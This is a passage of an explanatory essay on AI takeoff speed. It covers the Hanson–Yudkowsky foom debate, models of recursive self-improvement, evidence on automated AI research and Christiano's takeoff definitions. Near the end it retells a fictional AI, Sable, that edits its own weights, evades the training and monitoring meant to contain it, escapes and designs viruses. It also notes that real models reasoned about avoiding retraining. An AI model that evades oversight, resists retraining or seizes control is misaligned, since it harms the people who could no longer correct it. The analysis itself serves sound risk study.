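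Hanson stressed that this forecast did not depend on how quickly machines became more intelligent. Machines that could do most mental work as well as people would be enough. He expected fast emulations to work on better chips and emulation software, which is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, but his forecast did not require any single system to rewrite itself into something superhuman.

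An economy that doubles every month grows 2¹² = 4,096-fold in a year. Today's economy, with a doubling time of 15 years, grows by about 5 percent. If the economy doubled every month, a law that took eighteen months to pass would take effect in an economy about 260,000 times as large as the one lawmakers had in mind when they began. Even if the economy doubled every three months, it would be 64 times as large by then.

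Hanson thought that if the change were as gradual as the industrial revolution, output would be doubling annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from the old trend, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. He also thought growth might run into ultimate limits within a few years. The whole sequence would take about five years, roughly one parliamentary term, and he expected it to "marginalize" slow committees and regulators.

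Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about speed. Yudkowsky thought Hanson's forecast of a one-month doubling time was far too long for an economy containing an AI that could improve its own code and think millions of times faster than people. He also objected that the forecast would be far too short if the next great innovation were, say, a series of drugs that each added five points to people's IQ. In that case, he guessed, the doubling time would be about seven years. Hanson replied that his estimate covered all the possible innovations together and that he didn't expect each to produce the same rate. The difference between a takeoff of weeks and an economy that doubles every few weeks matters to a theorist of growth, but both are much too fast for a legislature that needs eighteen months to respond.

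### Could one project keep its lead?

Hanson's main objection was to the idea that one small project could outgrow everyone else. He argued that the advantage innovators gained had shrunk from the first humans to farming to industry, mainly because information leaked more easily. Humans displaced their nearest relatives almost entirely, because other species could not copy them. He estimated that about half of farming's spread came from farmers taking over territory and half from their neighbours learning to farm. Industry gave northern Europe a great deal of power, but the first industrial regions still needed the rest of the economy, and other countries could copy them.

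Hanson expected the same with emulations. Once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try. News of the first success would attract enormous investment, and he could not see how the leading project could be much more than a year ahead. It would then have to win regulatory approval, find customers and wait for businesses to reorganise, which might take months or years. The winner might make trillions of dollars, and a leading country might dominate others as Britain once did, but neither could simply take over.

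Hanson's estimate of a year's lead fits poorly with his estimate of growth. A year's lead matters little when the economy doubles every 15 years, but if it doubles every month, a rival that stays a year behind is thousands of times smaller than the leader. The lead would be safe for everyone else only if copying sped up along with growth, shrinking the gap from a year to days.

Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, doubted that the first project's secrets would leak to rivals. The project could choose a few experts who shared its aims and make millions of copies of them, and those copies would have little reason to leak. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project had failed to keep its work from the Soviet Union, because some of its scientists sympathised with communism, but had done better against the Nazis. He also doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood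 the stakes would leave such a project in private hands. In his scenario, a national project runs its loyal copies at thousands or millions of times human speed and extends its control from one country to the planet within days.

Hanson answered that a company seeking profit would choose people to emulate for their sanity and earning power, not fanatical loyalty, and that even twins fight. Neither could settle the point, because it depends on who builds the first emulation and why. So a local takeoff could follow from Hanson's own preferred technology, without a seed AI.

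Yudkowsky expected locality because he thought AI systems could not easily share what they had learned. Two programs with different designs would represent the same apple in different ways, so neither could use the other's knowledge directly. An improvement to one program's code would be even harder to transfer. He pointed out that a new program at the time might start from a standard set of examples but had to learn everything from them for itself. If this continued, and an AI found a way to improve itself, the gains would stay with it and compound. He accepted that this might change, but said Hanson had to show why it would.

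### Is foom the only reason to worry?

Locality, meaning how much AI progress is concentrated in one project, affects the danger because it determines what can still restrain the leading system. An AI company slightly ahead of ten others needs suppliers and customers, has to obey courts, and faces rivals who can unite against it. If one system becomes more powerful than everyone else combined, none of these can restrain it, and people have to rely on it having had good goals from the start.

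In 2017 Hanson turned this into an argument about priorities. Firms, cities and nations are more powerful than any individual, he wrote, yet law, competition, social norms and politics keep most of them under control, even though outsiders know little about their inner workings. He saw no reason the same methods would not work for AI. A developer that lost control of a system would suffer much of the harm itself, so it would have good reason to be careful, and the rest of the world could deal with the remaining problems once there were real systems to learn from. The main exception was foom, so he concluded that if foom is unlikely, work on AI risk is much less valuable to society now. He later added that the owners of a system undergoing foom would notice it.

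Hanson recognised another motive for concern, the wish to keep all future generations under the control of the present one. He thought this would be very hard and not obviously worthwhile, since every generation has to hand the world over to its successors. The disagreement is therefore partly about values. Someone who sees misaligned machines as successors will be less troubled by losing control to them than someone who sees them as a catastrophe.

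In 2008, Yudkowsky had already given the best reply to Hanson's argument. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that he was wrong about sharing, and that many AI systems would trade skills and discoveries and grow together, with none getting ahead. "The humans are not out of the woods," he wrote, because people could not install any of the improvements. They would be like a country that nobody can invest in and that cannot adopt new technology.

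Economists usually answer such worries with the law of comparative advantage, which says that a weaker party can still gain by trading with a stronger one. Yudkowsky pointed out that this assumes the weaker party's work is worth more than the effort of dealing with it. A machine that thinks thousands of times faster than we do has little reason to spend what feels like a year explaining a problem to a person for a slow and probably wrong answer.

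This reply also weakens the analogy with firms and nations. They consist of people and depend on them as workers, customers, soldiers and voters, which is largely why law and politics can restrain them. In an economy run by machines and doubling every month, firms and nations would need people for very little. Competition would still stop one AI from cheating another, but it wouldn't necessarily protect anyone who had nothing to offer. Hanson also forecast that regulators would have little influence, which makes it harder for him to rely on regulation.

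Hanson answered that people would own land and businesses whose value grew about as fast as the economy, so even a small share would keep them in comfort. He added that machines closely integrated with human society would have no more reason to attack people than tall people have to attack short people. Ownership would protect people's comfort only while the machines respected human property, and Shulman had already objected that no universal system of property rights exists and that many states would find war profitable. Hanson also suggested that weak AI systems would arrive before strong ones, and that people could use the friendlier ones to help control the rest. This is plausible, but people would need to know which systems were friendly, and on Hanson's own schedule they might have about three years after the first clear change in growth to find out.

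A small chance of foom therefore implies a small danger only if human institutions still work when progress is as fast as Hanson predicted. None of this shows that a shared takeoff would end badly.

### The record since 2008

Neither Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion nor Hanson's new era of growth has arrived, and the world economy still takes well over a decade to double. So far, there is more evidence about the assumptions behind the two forecasts than about the forecasts themselves.

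Hanson has done better on locality. The leading AI models come from several large companies in more than one country, which spend heavily and seldom stay far ahead of one another for long. Methods spread through papers, people who change jobs, and models that anyone can download. Yudkowsky's claim about sharing has held up especially poorly, because developers now routinely adapt models that others trained, or train one model on the outputs of another. Hanson was also right that machines would need to inherit a great deal of human knowledge, since language models get most of theirs from vast amounts of human writing.

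He was less successful in predicting what kind of machine would inherit. In 2008 he guessed that brain emulation would take two to six decades and come before AI that programmers had designed. Nobody has emulated a human brain, while AI systems that do not copy one already do many kinds of intellectual work. During the debate he also defended Cyc, a project whose staff had spent more than twenty years entering common-sense facts by hand. Yudkowsky dismissed it as words without understanding, and today's leading systems gain their abilities by learning from data instead.

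Yudkowsky was right about generality too. He argued that a machine that could replace a person in one demanding job could learn many others, so AI would not consist mainly of narrow specialists that could match a human only as a group. A single language model can now write programs, translate and discuss medicine, and a better training method often improves all of these skills at once. This is unlike Hanson's city, where somebody has to fix each street separately. But general methods have not produced a local takeoff, because competitors could adopt them too.

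Yudkowsky has since claimed that what happened fits his side of the debate better than Hanson's. That is fair on emulation and generality, but not yet on locality. AI has also reached human level on many tasks fairly steadily, mostly through the work of human researchers, and he had said that this path would count somewhat against his view. His analysis implies that progress should stop being steady once AI can do AI research itself, and AI systems have only recently begun to take over parts of that work.

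## How fast could AI improve itself when each improvement needs training and experiments?

Even if AI takes over AI research, progress will still have to wait for experiments and training runs. Early descriptions of a seed AI left out this delay.

### One turn of the loop

Each round of improvement begins with an idea, such as a better way to choose training data. Researchers write the code and try the idea on small models, which may take hours, and then on larger ones, which may take weeks. If it works, the developer uses it in the next big training run, tests the resulting model and puts it to work on the next idea. AI already does much of the coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff who wrote their own code until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 had agents that could write and edit whole files.

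The big training run is usually the longest single wait and can take three months or more, though developers can skip it when further training of an existing model is enough. But experiments use more computing power than final training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing power on experiments in 2024 and 10 percent on final training runs.

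If AI speeds up only some stages of its own improvement, the other stages limit how much time it saves. Suppose a round of improvement takes 24 weeks, 12 for training and 12 for researchers' work. If AI makes the researchers' work ten times faster, the round still takes more than 13 weeks, and no further speed-up of that work can bring it below 12. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its model Claude produces so much code that human review has become the constraint.

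Some loops are far shorter or longer than this one. Ord's examples range from seconds, for redesigning the software around a model, to decades, for inventing a successor to the most advanced chip-making process. He expects the shortest loops to run out of gains quickly, because they leave most of what makes an AI good at research unchanged. The self-editing models described earlier changed their own weights within hours, but their gains faded after a few rounds.

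### Seventeen months to a tenfold speed-up

What would happen if AI did all the research? Chan and colleagues work through a simple model in the supplement to their paper. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. Then the speed at which software improves is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate of A falls as A rises, and falls more steeply when β is larger.

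Once research is fully automated, the researchers are themselves software. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so E is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation gives a growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). The two exponents are usually compared using the ratio r = λ/β. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, stays at the same rate if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1. This ratio puts Hanson's 1996 objection in terms that people can try to measure, namely whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the work.

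For their example, Chan and colleagues average estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for three fields of AI research. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of how long better software alone takes to halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A must double about 8.5 times. Rounded up to nine doublings, the total is

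4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

| Doubling | Length in months | Months since the start | Software quality (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 7.9 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 16 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 14.0 | 32 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 15.1 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 16.0 | 128 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 16.7 | 256 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 17.2 | 512 |

The first four doublings would take about 12.5 months and the last five less than 5 months. By the end, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The effect would be smaller in the first year. After 12.5 months, software would be 16 times better than at the start, compared with about 7 times if the pace had never changed.

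The seventeen months start only once AI does all AI research, which hasn't happened. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028, and they think people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years.

### How reliable is the example?

The estimates of r are very uncertain. The central estimates for the three fields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90 percent credible intervals, which probably contain the true values, are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three intervals include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

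The value of λ, 1.40, is also surprisingly high. Growth models of this kind usually assume that λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, β would be about 0.72, and a tenfold speed-up would need twelve doublings and about 23 months, which is noticeably slower but doesn't change the overall conclusion.

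Chan and colleagues give reasons why the true r could be lower or higher than estimated. The historical data come from years when developers were also buying many more chips, so some of the apparent software progress may have depended on hardware, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's main training, which could make them too low. The economic model treats a more capable AI as a proportionally larger number of researchers, although even a huge number of mediocre scientists may be unable to replace one exceptional one. Economists have tested such models mainly against growth of a few percent a year, so nobody knows whether they hold when growth is many times faster.

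*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects that a single measure of software quality combines. Better software lets the same chips do more research and lets AI take over tasks that only people could do before. In the paper's model, research requires every kind of task, so more AI labour cannot make up for tasks that still need a person. The speed of an intelligence explosion therefore depends partly on how quickly AI takes over the remaining human tasks.

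Progress can be fast without r being above 1. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks meant to take a person up to eight hours. If AI reached expert level while using as many tokens per task as today, that computing power could do the work of roughly 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The leading companies currently employ thousands. The 17-month example starts at today's pace, so it leaves out any jump in speed from adding this workforce.

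Suppose the new workforce shortened the first doubling to one month, but r was only 0.9 and each later doubling took 7 percent longer than the one before. Nine doublings would then take about 12 months. Progress would slow throughout but still reach the same level five months earlier than in the accelerating example. So r determines whether an explosion keeps accelerating, which is not quite the same as whether people could keep up with it.

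### Why generation time matters

If the doublings in the table went on forever, they would all fit into just under 19 months, and software quality would become infinite. Nobody expects this to happen, but it shows that the equation treats improvement as continuous, as though each tiny gain immediately helped produce the next.

Ord instead counts separate turns of the loop, each with its own generation time. Ability is still finite after any finite number of turns, so it can become infinite by a particular date only if infinitely many turns can happen before then. Mathematicians call such a date a vertical asymptote. Ord proves that growth has one if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and ability eventually passes every finite level.

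Growth can reach a vertical asymptote only if generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. In Yudkowsky's halving series, infinitely many generations fit into 48 months. But if successive generations take 1 month, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the times still approach zero while their total grows without limit, so there is no vertical asymptote, however large the gain from each generation. If generation times do shrink fast enough, even small and shrinking gains can produce an asymptote, provided that the sum of the gains has no limit.

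Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time needed to produce each new generation of AI can shrink arbitrarily close to zero. He expects a minimum, set by whatever steps have to take time in the real world. After that minimum is reached, ability grows exponentially at a steady rate if each generation multiplies it by the same factor. An intelligence explosion might therefore begin at the pace of human research, accelerate while AI shortens each generation, continue at a much faster steady rate, and level off as ability approaches some limit.

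This result does not by itself rule out an overnight takeoff, because a curve can be extremely steep without becoming vertical. But each round of improvement would have to be very short. As in the earlier example of a seed AI, 49 gains of 10 percent make a program about a hundred times better. To finish in a twelve-hour night, each round could take at most about 15 minutes. If each took a week, the whole process would take 11 months, and if each took three months, 12 years. A large training run may bring much more than a 10 percent gain. Even if each three-month run made the system ten times better, the two runs needed would still take six months.

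Today's kind of AI could take off overnight only if a very short self-improvement loop kept producing large gains, or if a single change had an enormous effect. There is little sign of such a loop so far, and a better training method can't produce an enormous gain until someone has trained a model with it.

The end of the 17-month example has the same problem. Its last doubling takes two weeks, much less than a large training run. Quicker kinds of training might supply the improvement. If they couldn't, and the research somehow kept pace in the meantime, the last four doublings would have to arrive together, in a single model sixteen times better than its predecessor. Ord lists larger jumps between releases among the dangers of recursive self-improvement, because people would have no chance to learn from the systems in between.

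He also warns against treating his theorem as reassurance. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

### Could a shortage of computing power stop it?

Millions of artificial researchers would be of limited use if they had too few chips to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily research labour can replace computing power. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

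Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If researchers' wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimizes its costs uses σ percent more computing power per researcher. If σ is above 1, researchers and computing power are good substitutes, and a large enough research staff can make up for a shortage of chips, for instance by designing experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, each is of little use without the other. In that case, the output of a fixed stock of chips would grow explosively only if new ideas became easier to find so quickly that a constant human staff could also have caused an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

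Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways and got opposite answers. When they treated computing power itself as the input to research, σ was 2.58, which would allow an explosion. But as the best models get larger, experiments close to their size need more computing power. When they treated the number of such experiments as the input, σ was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing. More efficient software doesn't remove this limit, because it reduces the computing power needed for research experiments and for training the best models by the same proportion.

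Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that their second estimate "could be badly wrong" if it did. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much computing power as its final training runs in 2024. The two sources may define research differently, but the gap shows how little outsiders know about how OpenAI divides its computing power.

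The disagreement is about whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and better research might improve these predictions. But some methods help large models far more than small ones, so small experiments can miss them. Even if computing power turns out to be a bottleneck, one estimate has the world's total growing about 3.3-fold a year. That would let research keep accelerating for a time, though the pace would depend partly on how fast factories can make chips.

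Data could also become scarce, since internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own attempts because a computer can quickly check the answers, but checking answers in biology often requires a laboratory. AI research is closer to programming in this respect, so AI might get much better at improving AI before it gets equally good at other work.

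### Has the acceleration begun?

Cunningham and colleagues use the term *self-sustaining acceleration* for the point at which AI alone can accelerate AI progress, without more staff or chips. Reaching that point requires the product of three quantities to be greater than 1.

The first is how much software efficiency improves for a given increase in research effort. This is essentially r, which they set at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much a more capable AI adds to research effort. The third is how much capability increases when software becomes more efficient. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Existing data suggest that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

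On these figures, the loop sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15 percent more productive, so that 4.5 points roughly double research productivity. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that each point has added about 9 percent since coding agents arrived. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of the software raises research productivity by only about 50 percent. So the loop does not yet sustain itself, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger.

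The margin is smaller than it looks. If r were about 1.4, as in the 17-month example, the threshold would fall from 15 percent to 11. Two researchers who co-wrote the paper call the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

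An acceleration could also be brief, because AI may greatly improve one part of the process and leave another unchanged. If two steps each account for half the cost of training a model, making one of them free only halves the total. Some components also have little room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity and so can become at most twice as efficient.

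Most direct evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic reported on 17 September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, meaning that AI completes this work with only high-level human supervision (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The share had been about 1 percent early in the year. That is a large rise, but it doesn't show how much faster the research is going. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

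Staff at Anthropic reported earlier in 2026 that a model called Claude Mythos Preview made them roughly four times as productive, but the company estimated that AI would have to help about ten times as much as it then did to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate. Its author guesses that overall progress would double if researchers worked about five times faster, and he reads another forecasting model as putting the figure at about eight times. If he is right, a real fourfold gain would nearly double the pace of progress, so either the staff overestimated the benefit or the company underestimated its effect. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration.

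A newer assessment suggests a greater change. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and reported on 5 November 2026 that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. METR reached its own conclusions but depended on data from Anthropic, which also redacted much of the report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He said METR also found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, and that the pace could accelerate further by default.

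A company can double its pace by buying chips and hiring people, so a doubled pace doesn't establish that the loop sustains itself. A few more months of rising growth wouldn't settle the matter either. Ord gives the example of an AI whose ability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. That pattern could continue indefinitely without a vertical asymptote, even though it might look as though it were heading for one. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* finds existing evidence insufficient for forecasting how the automation of AI research will develop, and warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

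Still, a doubling within a year is substantial. By comparison, the pace roughly triples in the first year of the 17-month example, where AI does all the research and nothing slows it down.

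## Does the argument fail if there is no sudden jump?

The 17-month example has no sudden jump. Each doubling comes a little sooner than the last, but all of the doublings follow from the same equation, so anyone who knew the exponents could draw the whole curve in advance. If the argument for catastrophe depends on a jump well above the earlier trend, even an intelligence explosion like this one would not support it.

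### The five steps without a jump

Continued progress is enough for developers to build very capable AI. Chess and Go programs reached the level of the best human players and then went well beyond it, and a program that improves gradually passes that level as surely as one that improves suddenly.

Misaligned goals don't require a sudden jump either. Developers shape a neural network by gradient descent and can't specify its goals or read them off afterwards, however much each model improves on the last. An earlier version of this step may have depended on a jump. According to Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025), Yudkowsky argued in 2006 that an AI's values would change drastically while it improved itself into a superintelligence. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, disputes this in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025).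 He remembers the argument being that nobody knew how to write down the right values, or a process that would arrive at them. Slow progress would give researchers longer to learn how to instil good goals, but whether they learn soon enough belongs to the last step of the argument, which is about correcting the error in time.

The claim that power is useful for almost any goal does not depend on how quickly AI improves. Money is as useful to a firm that took a century to grow as to one that took a year. Thorstad's objections to the theorems behind this claim do not depend on speed either.

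Collier points out that no level of intelligence guarantees that an AI could take power, because success also depends on what it is up against. She expects a wide range of ability in which AI surpasses human experts but still cannot defeat everyone, partly because plans that rely on new biology would need slow laboratory experiments. If progress is smooth, the defenders will also have AI almost as good as the attacker's, but a sudden jump could remove that protection.

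But AI could also outgrow people's defences gradually, and more than one system could be involved. In the online supplement to their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, call it "a hard call" whether a single dominant AI will emerge (quoted in *Contra Collier on IABIED*). In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) describe a future with billions of AI agents that are better than the best people at almost everything and think much faster. Such a population might take control even if no agent in it were far more capable than its predecessor.

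The dispute over jumps is therefore mostly about whether people can correct misalignment in time. Pessimists say there will be a critical try, the first system able to take control if it is misaligned, and that earlier systems won't have taught people enough to align it. A jump would support both claims.

### How fast is a "slow" takeoff?

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discuss, defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano also expected output to double over eight years before it first doubled over two.

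Output that doubles in four years grows about 19 percent a year, and output that doubles in one year grows 100 percent. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, world output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of slightly under 3 percent a year. The "slow" path therefore includes four years in which the economy grows more than six times as fast as it does now, followed by a single year in which it doubles again.

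A LessWrong post, *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, gives a simple model of how this could happen. Suppose AI does the same kinds of work as people and its output triples every year. The figures below assume that human output stays at 100 units.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
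| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. But AI's share of world output rises from about 1 percent to half in those four years, and to three quarters a year later. Growth looks normal in the first year and reaches 7 percent in the second, two years before AI produces as much as all of humanity.

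Tom Davidson's more detailed model gives a similar timescale. As Astral Codex Ten's *davidson on takeoff speeds* summarises it, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and systems well beyond human ability follow within another year. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, compares this progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still dangerous to ski down.

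### What did Christiano and Yudkowsky dispute in 2021?

Christiano argues that progress will be smooth because before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, and people will already be using it. If investors can raise a large sum to train a system that could take over the world, others would have found it worthwhile six months earlier to spend half as much on one that could only transform it. He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, telling Yudkowsky that if the final system could undergo an intelligence explosion in a day, a system from years earlier could have done so in a month, and the explosion would have happened then.

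Yudkowsky accepted that there would be precursors but not that they would have large effects. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining and produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but none of them flew at a fifth of its speed. No earlier currency had 95 percent of the ideas behind Bitcoin and a tenth of its transactions. So a technology can develop smoothly while its effects change abruptly.

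Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to about 200, society changes completely, even though the rate of improvement is the same.

They also returned to Yudkowsky's old example of chimpanzees and humans. Christiano answered that natural selection had never selected for skill in science or engineering, so easy improvements in those abilities could go unused for millions of years. AI companies, he argued, are always looking for useful abilities and would find such improvements along the way. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but forgets to hire anyone to sell them. Its sales would leap once it corrected the mistake, but few companies overlook something so profitable. Yudkowsky replied that the example still proves that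 a small change in a mind's design can make it capable of an enormous range of new tasks, regardless of what evolution was selecting for.

The chance of a large jump also depends on how crowded the field is. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that broke the earlier trend in computer Go. Christiano thought the trend broke because a large laboratory took over a problem that individual programmers had been working on. He expected the most advanced AI to come from an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars on research, where nobody could easily pull far ahead. If he is right, large jumps become less likely as investment grows, though a neglected idea could still produce one.

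Christiano and Yudkowsky could not settle the matter with a bet. Christiano expected coding assistants to improve gradually and to make programming much faster before anything drastic happened. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's coding model at the time, stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two. Coding tools have since improved gradually, as Christiano expected. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because he had made no firm prediction about the years before an AI catastrophe. Christiano complained that someone who predicts so little in advance shouldn't claim afterwards that events proved him right.

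Yudkowsky also rejected world output as a measure. He expected growth to stay near its usual rate until AI killed everyone, because regulation would keep useful inventions out of the economy. He said that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that the years of delay came from getting permission to sell it. If that is right, AI could improve smoothly in the laboratory and still produce a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. The definition therefore covers both how AI progresses and how quickly people put it to use.

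Yudkowsky's most important claim for the larger argument was that it made little difference whether takeoff was slow or fast. He imagined a case in which crude AI persuades voters to open borders and allow more housing, and so doubles world output over four years before anyone develops the kind that ends the world. This would be a slow takeoff, and he commented, "FINE. SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES." He clearly did not think his pessimism depended on winning the debate, although his comment is not an argument for that view.

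### A fast scenario without a jump

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which continuous progress still ends in disaster. They extrapolated existing trends, ran war games, and wrote the story one period at a time. In the "race" ending, AI systems take over AI research, become superhuman and kill everyone, while the "slowdown" ending is better. The takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence happens during 2027. They later added that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

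People in the scenario have many chances to see the danger. They lose control because they keep making AI more capable when they could still stop, and competition between developers makes stopping harder. Collier describes it as a story in which humanity could have succeeded but fails for believable human reasons. The scenario would also count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, since an economy growing at about 3 percent a year could not have doubled in the four years before the end of 2027.

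In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted. By July, preliminary analysis of newer data had raised the estimate to about 75 percent. At the 65 percent pace, the scenario's one-year takeoff would last from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. Leaving aside any acceleration from AI itself, they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further.

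Their outlook changed in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) combined METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled with METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If both are right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. This is consistent with the earlier grading, which compared many measures with the scenario, but it suggests that progress could soon catch up. All the forecasters involved now think that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance slightly below 50 percent and warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

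Others think the scenario is much too fast. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites internal data from OpenAI and Google on the research tasks that AI completes in practice. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could finish with 80 percent reliability grew far more slowly than the scenario implies. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because it has not published comparable detail. METR's estimate is about Anthropic, so the two sides are partly describing different companies. They disagree about how quickly AI is improving, but neither side's position depends on a sudden jump.

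### Sixteen hours overnight

Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a fictional story about how AI might take over. A company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which has three technical advances over earlier models. One lets it reason mostly in long lists of numbers instead of English. Engineers then leave it to think for sixteen hours overnight.

During the night, Sable works out that new skills would be useful and that it can acquire them by changing its own weights. It finds a way around the training meant to stop it from breaking out of its data centre. Its thinking shifts into concepts that the company's monitoring tools cannot follow. After it escapes, its plan takes months to carry out and involves drugs and viruses it designs.

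According to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Yudkowsky and Soares chose a story about an AI that cannot improve itself very much until long after people have lost control. They wanted to show that the danger does not require an intelligence explosion. Collier thinks the story still depends on a radical discontinuity, because overnight the AI gains both the desire and the ability to escape.

A commenter who defended the book replied that neither was really new. The book mentions real models that had reasoned about how to avoid being retrained as early as 2024. He also thought the three advances were no larger than those that separated GPT-4 from OpenAI's later models, which learned to use tools and to work through problems on a private scratchpad, and were trained on data that other models had generated. Even if ability rises smoothly, a plan that has always failed has to succeed for the first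 time at some point.

Another commenter thought that part of Collier's objection still held, because the shift in Sable's thinking makes it more capable and defeats the monitoring tools at the same moment. But he added that monitoring could fail without the gain in ability. If a completely earnest model learns sarcasm, a humourless overseer may misread what it means, even though the model has become hardly any more powerful.

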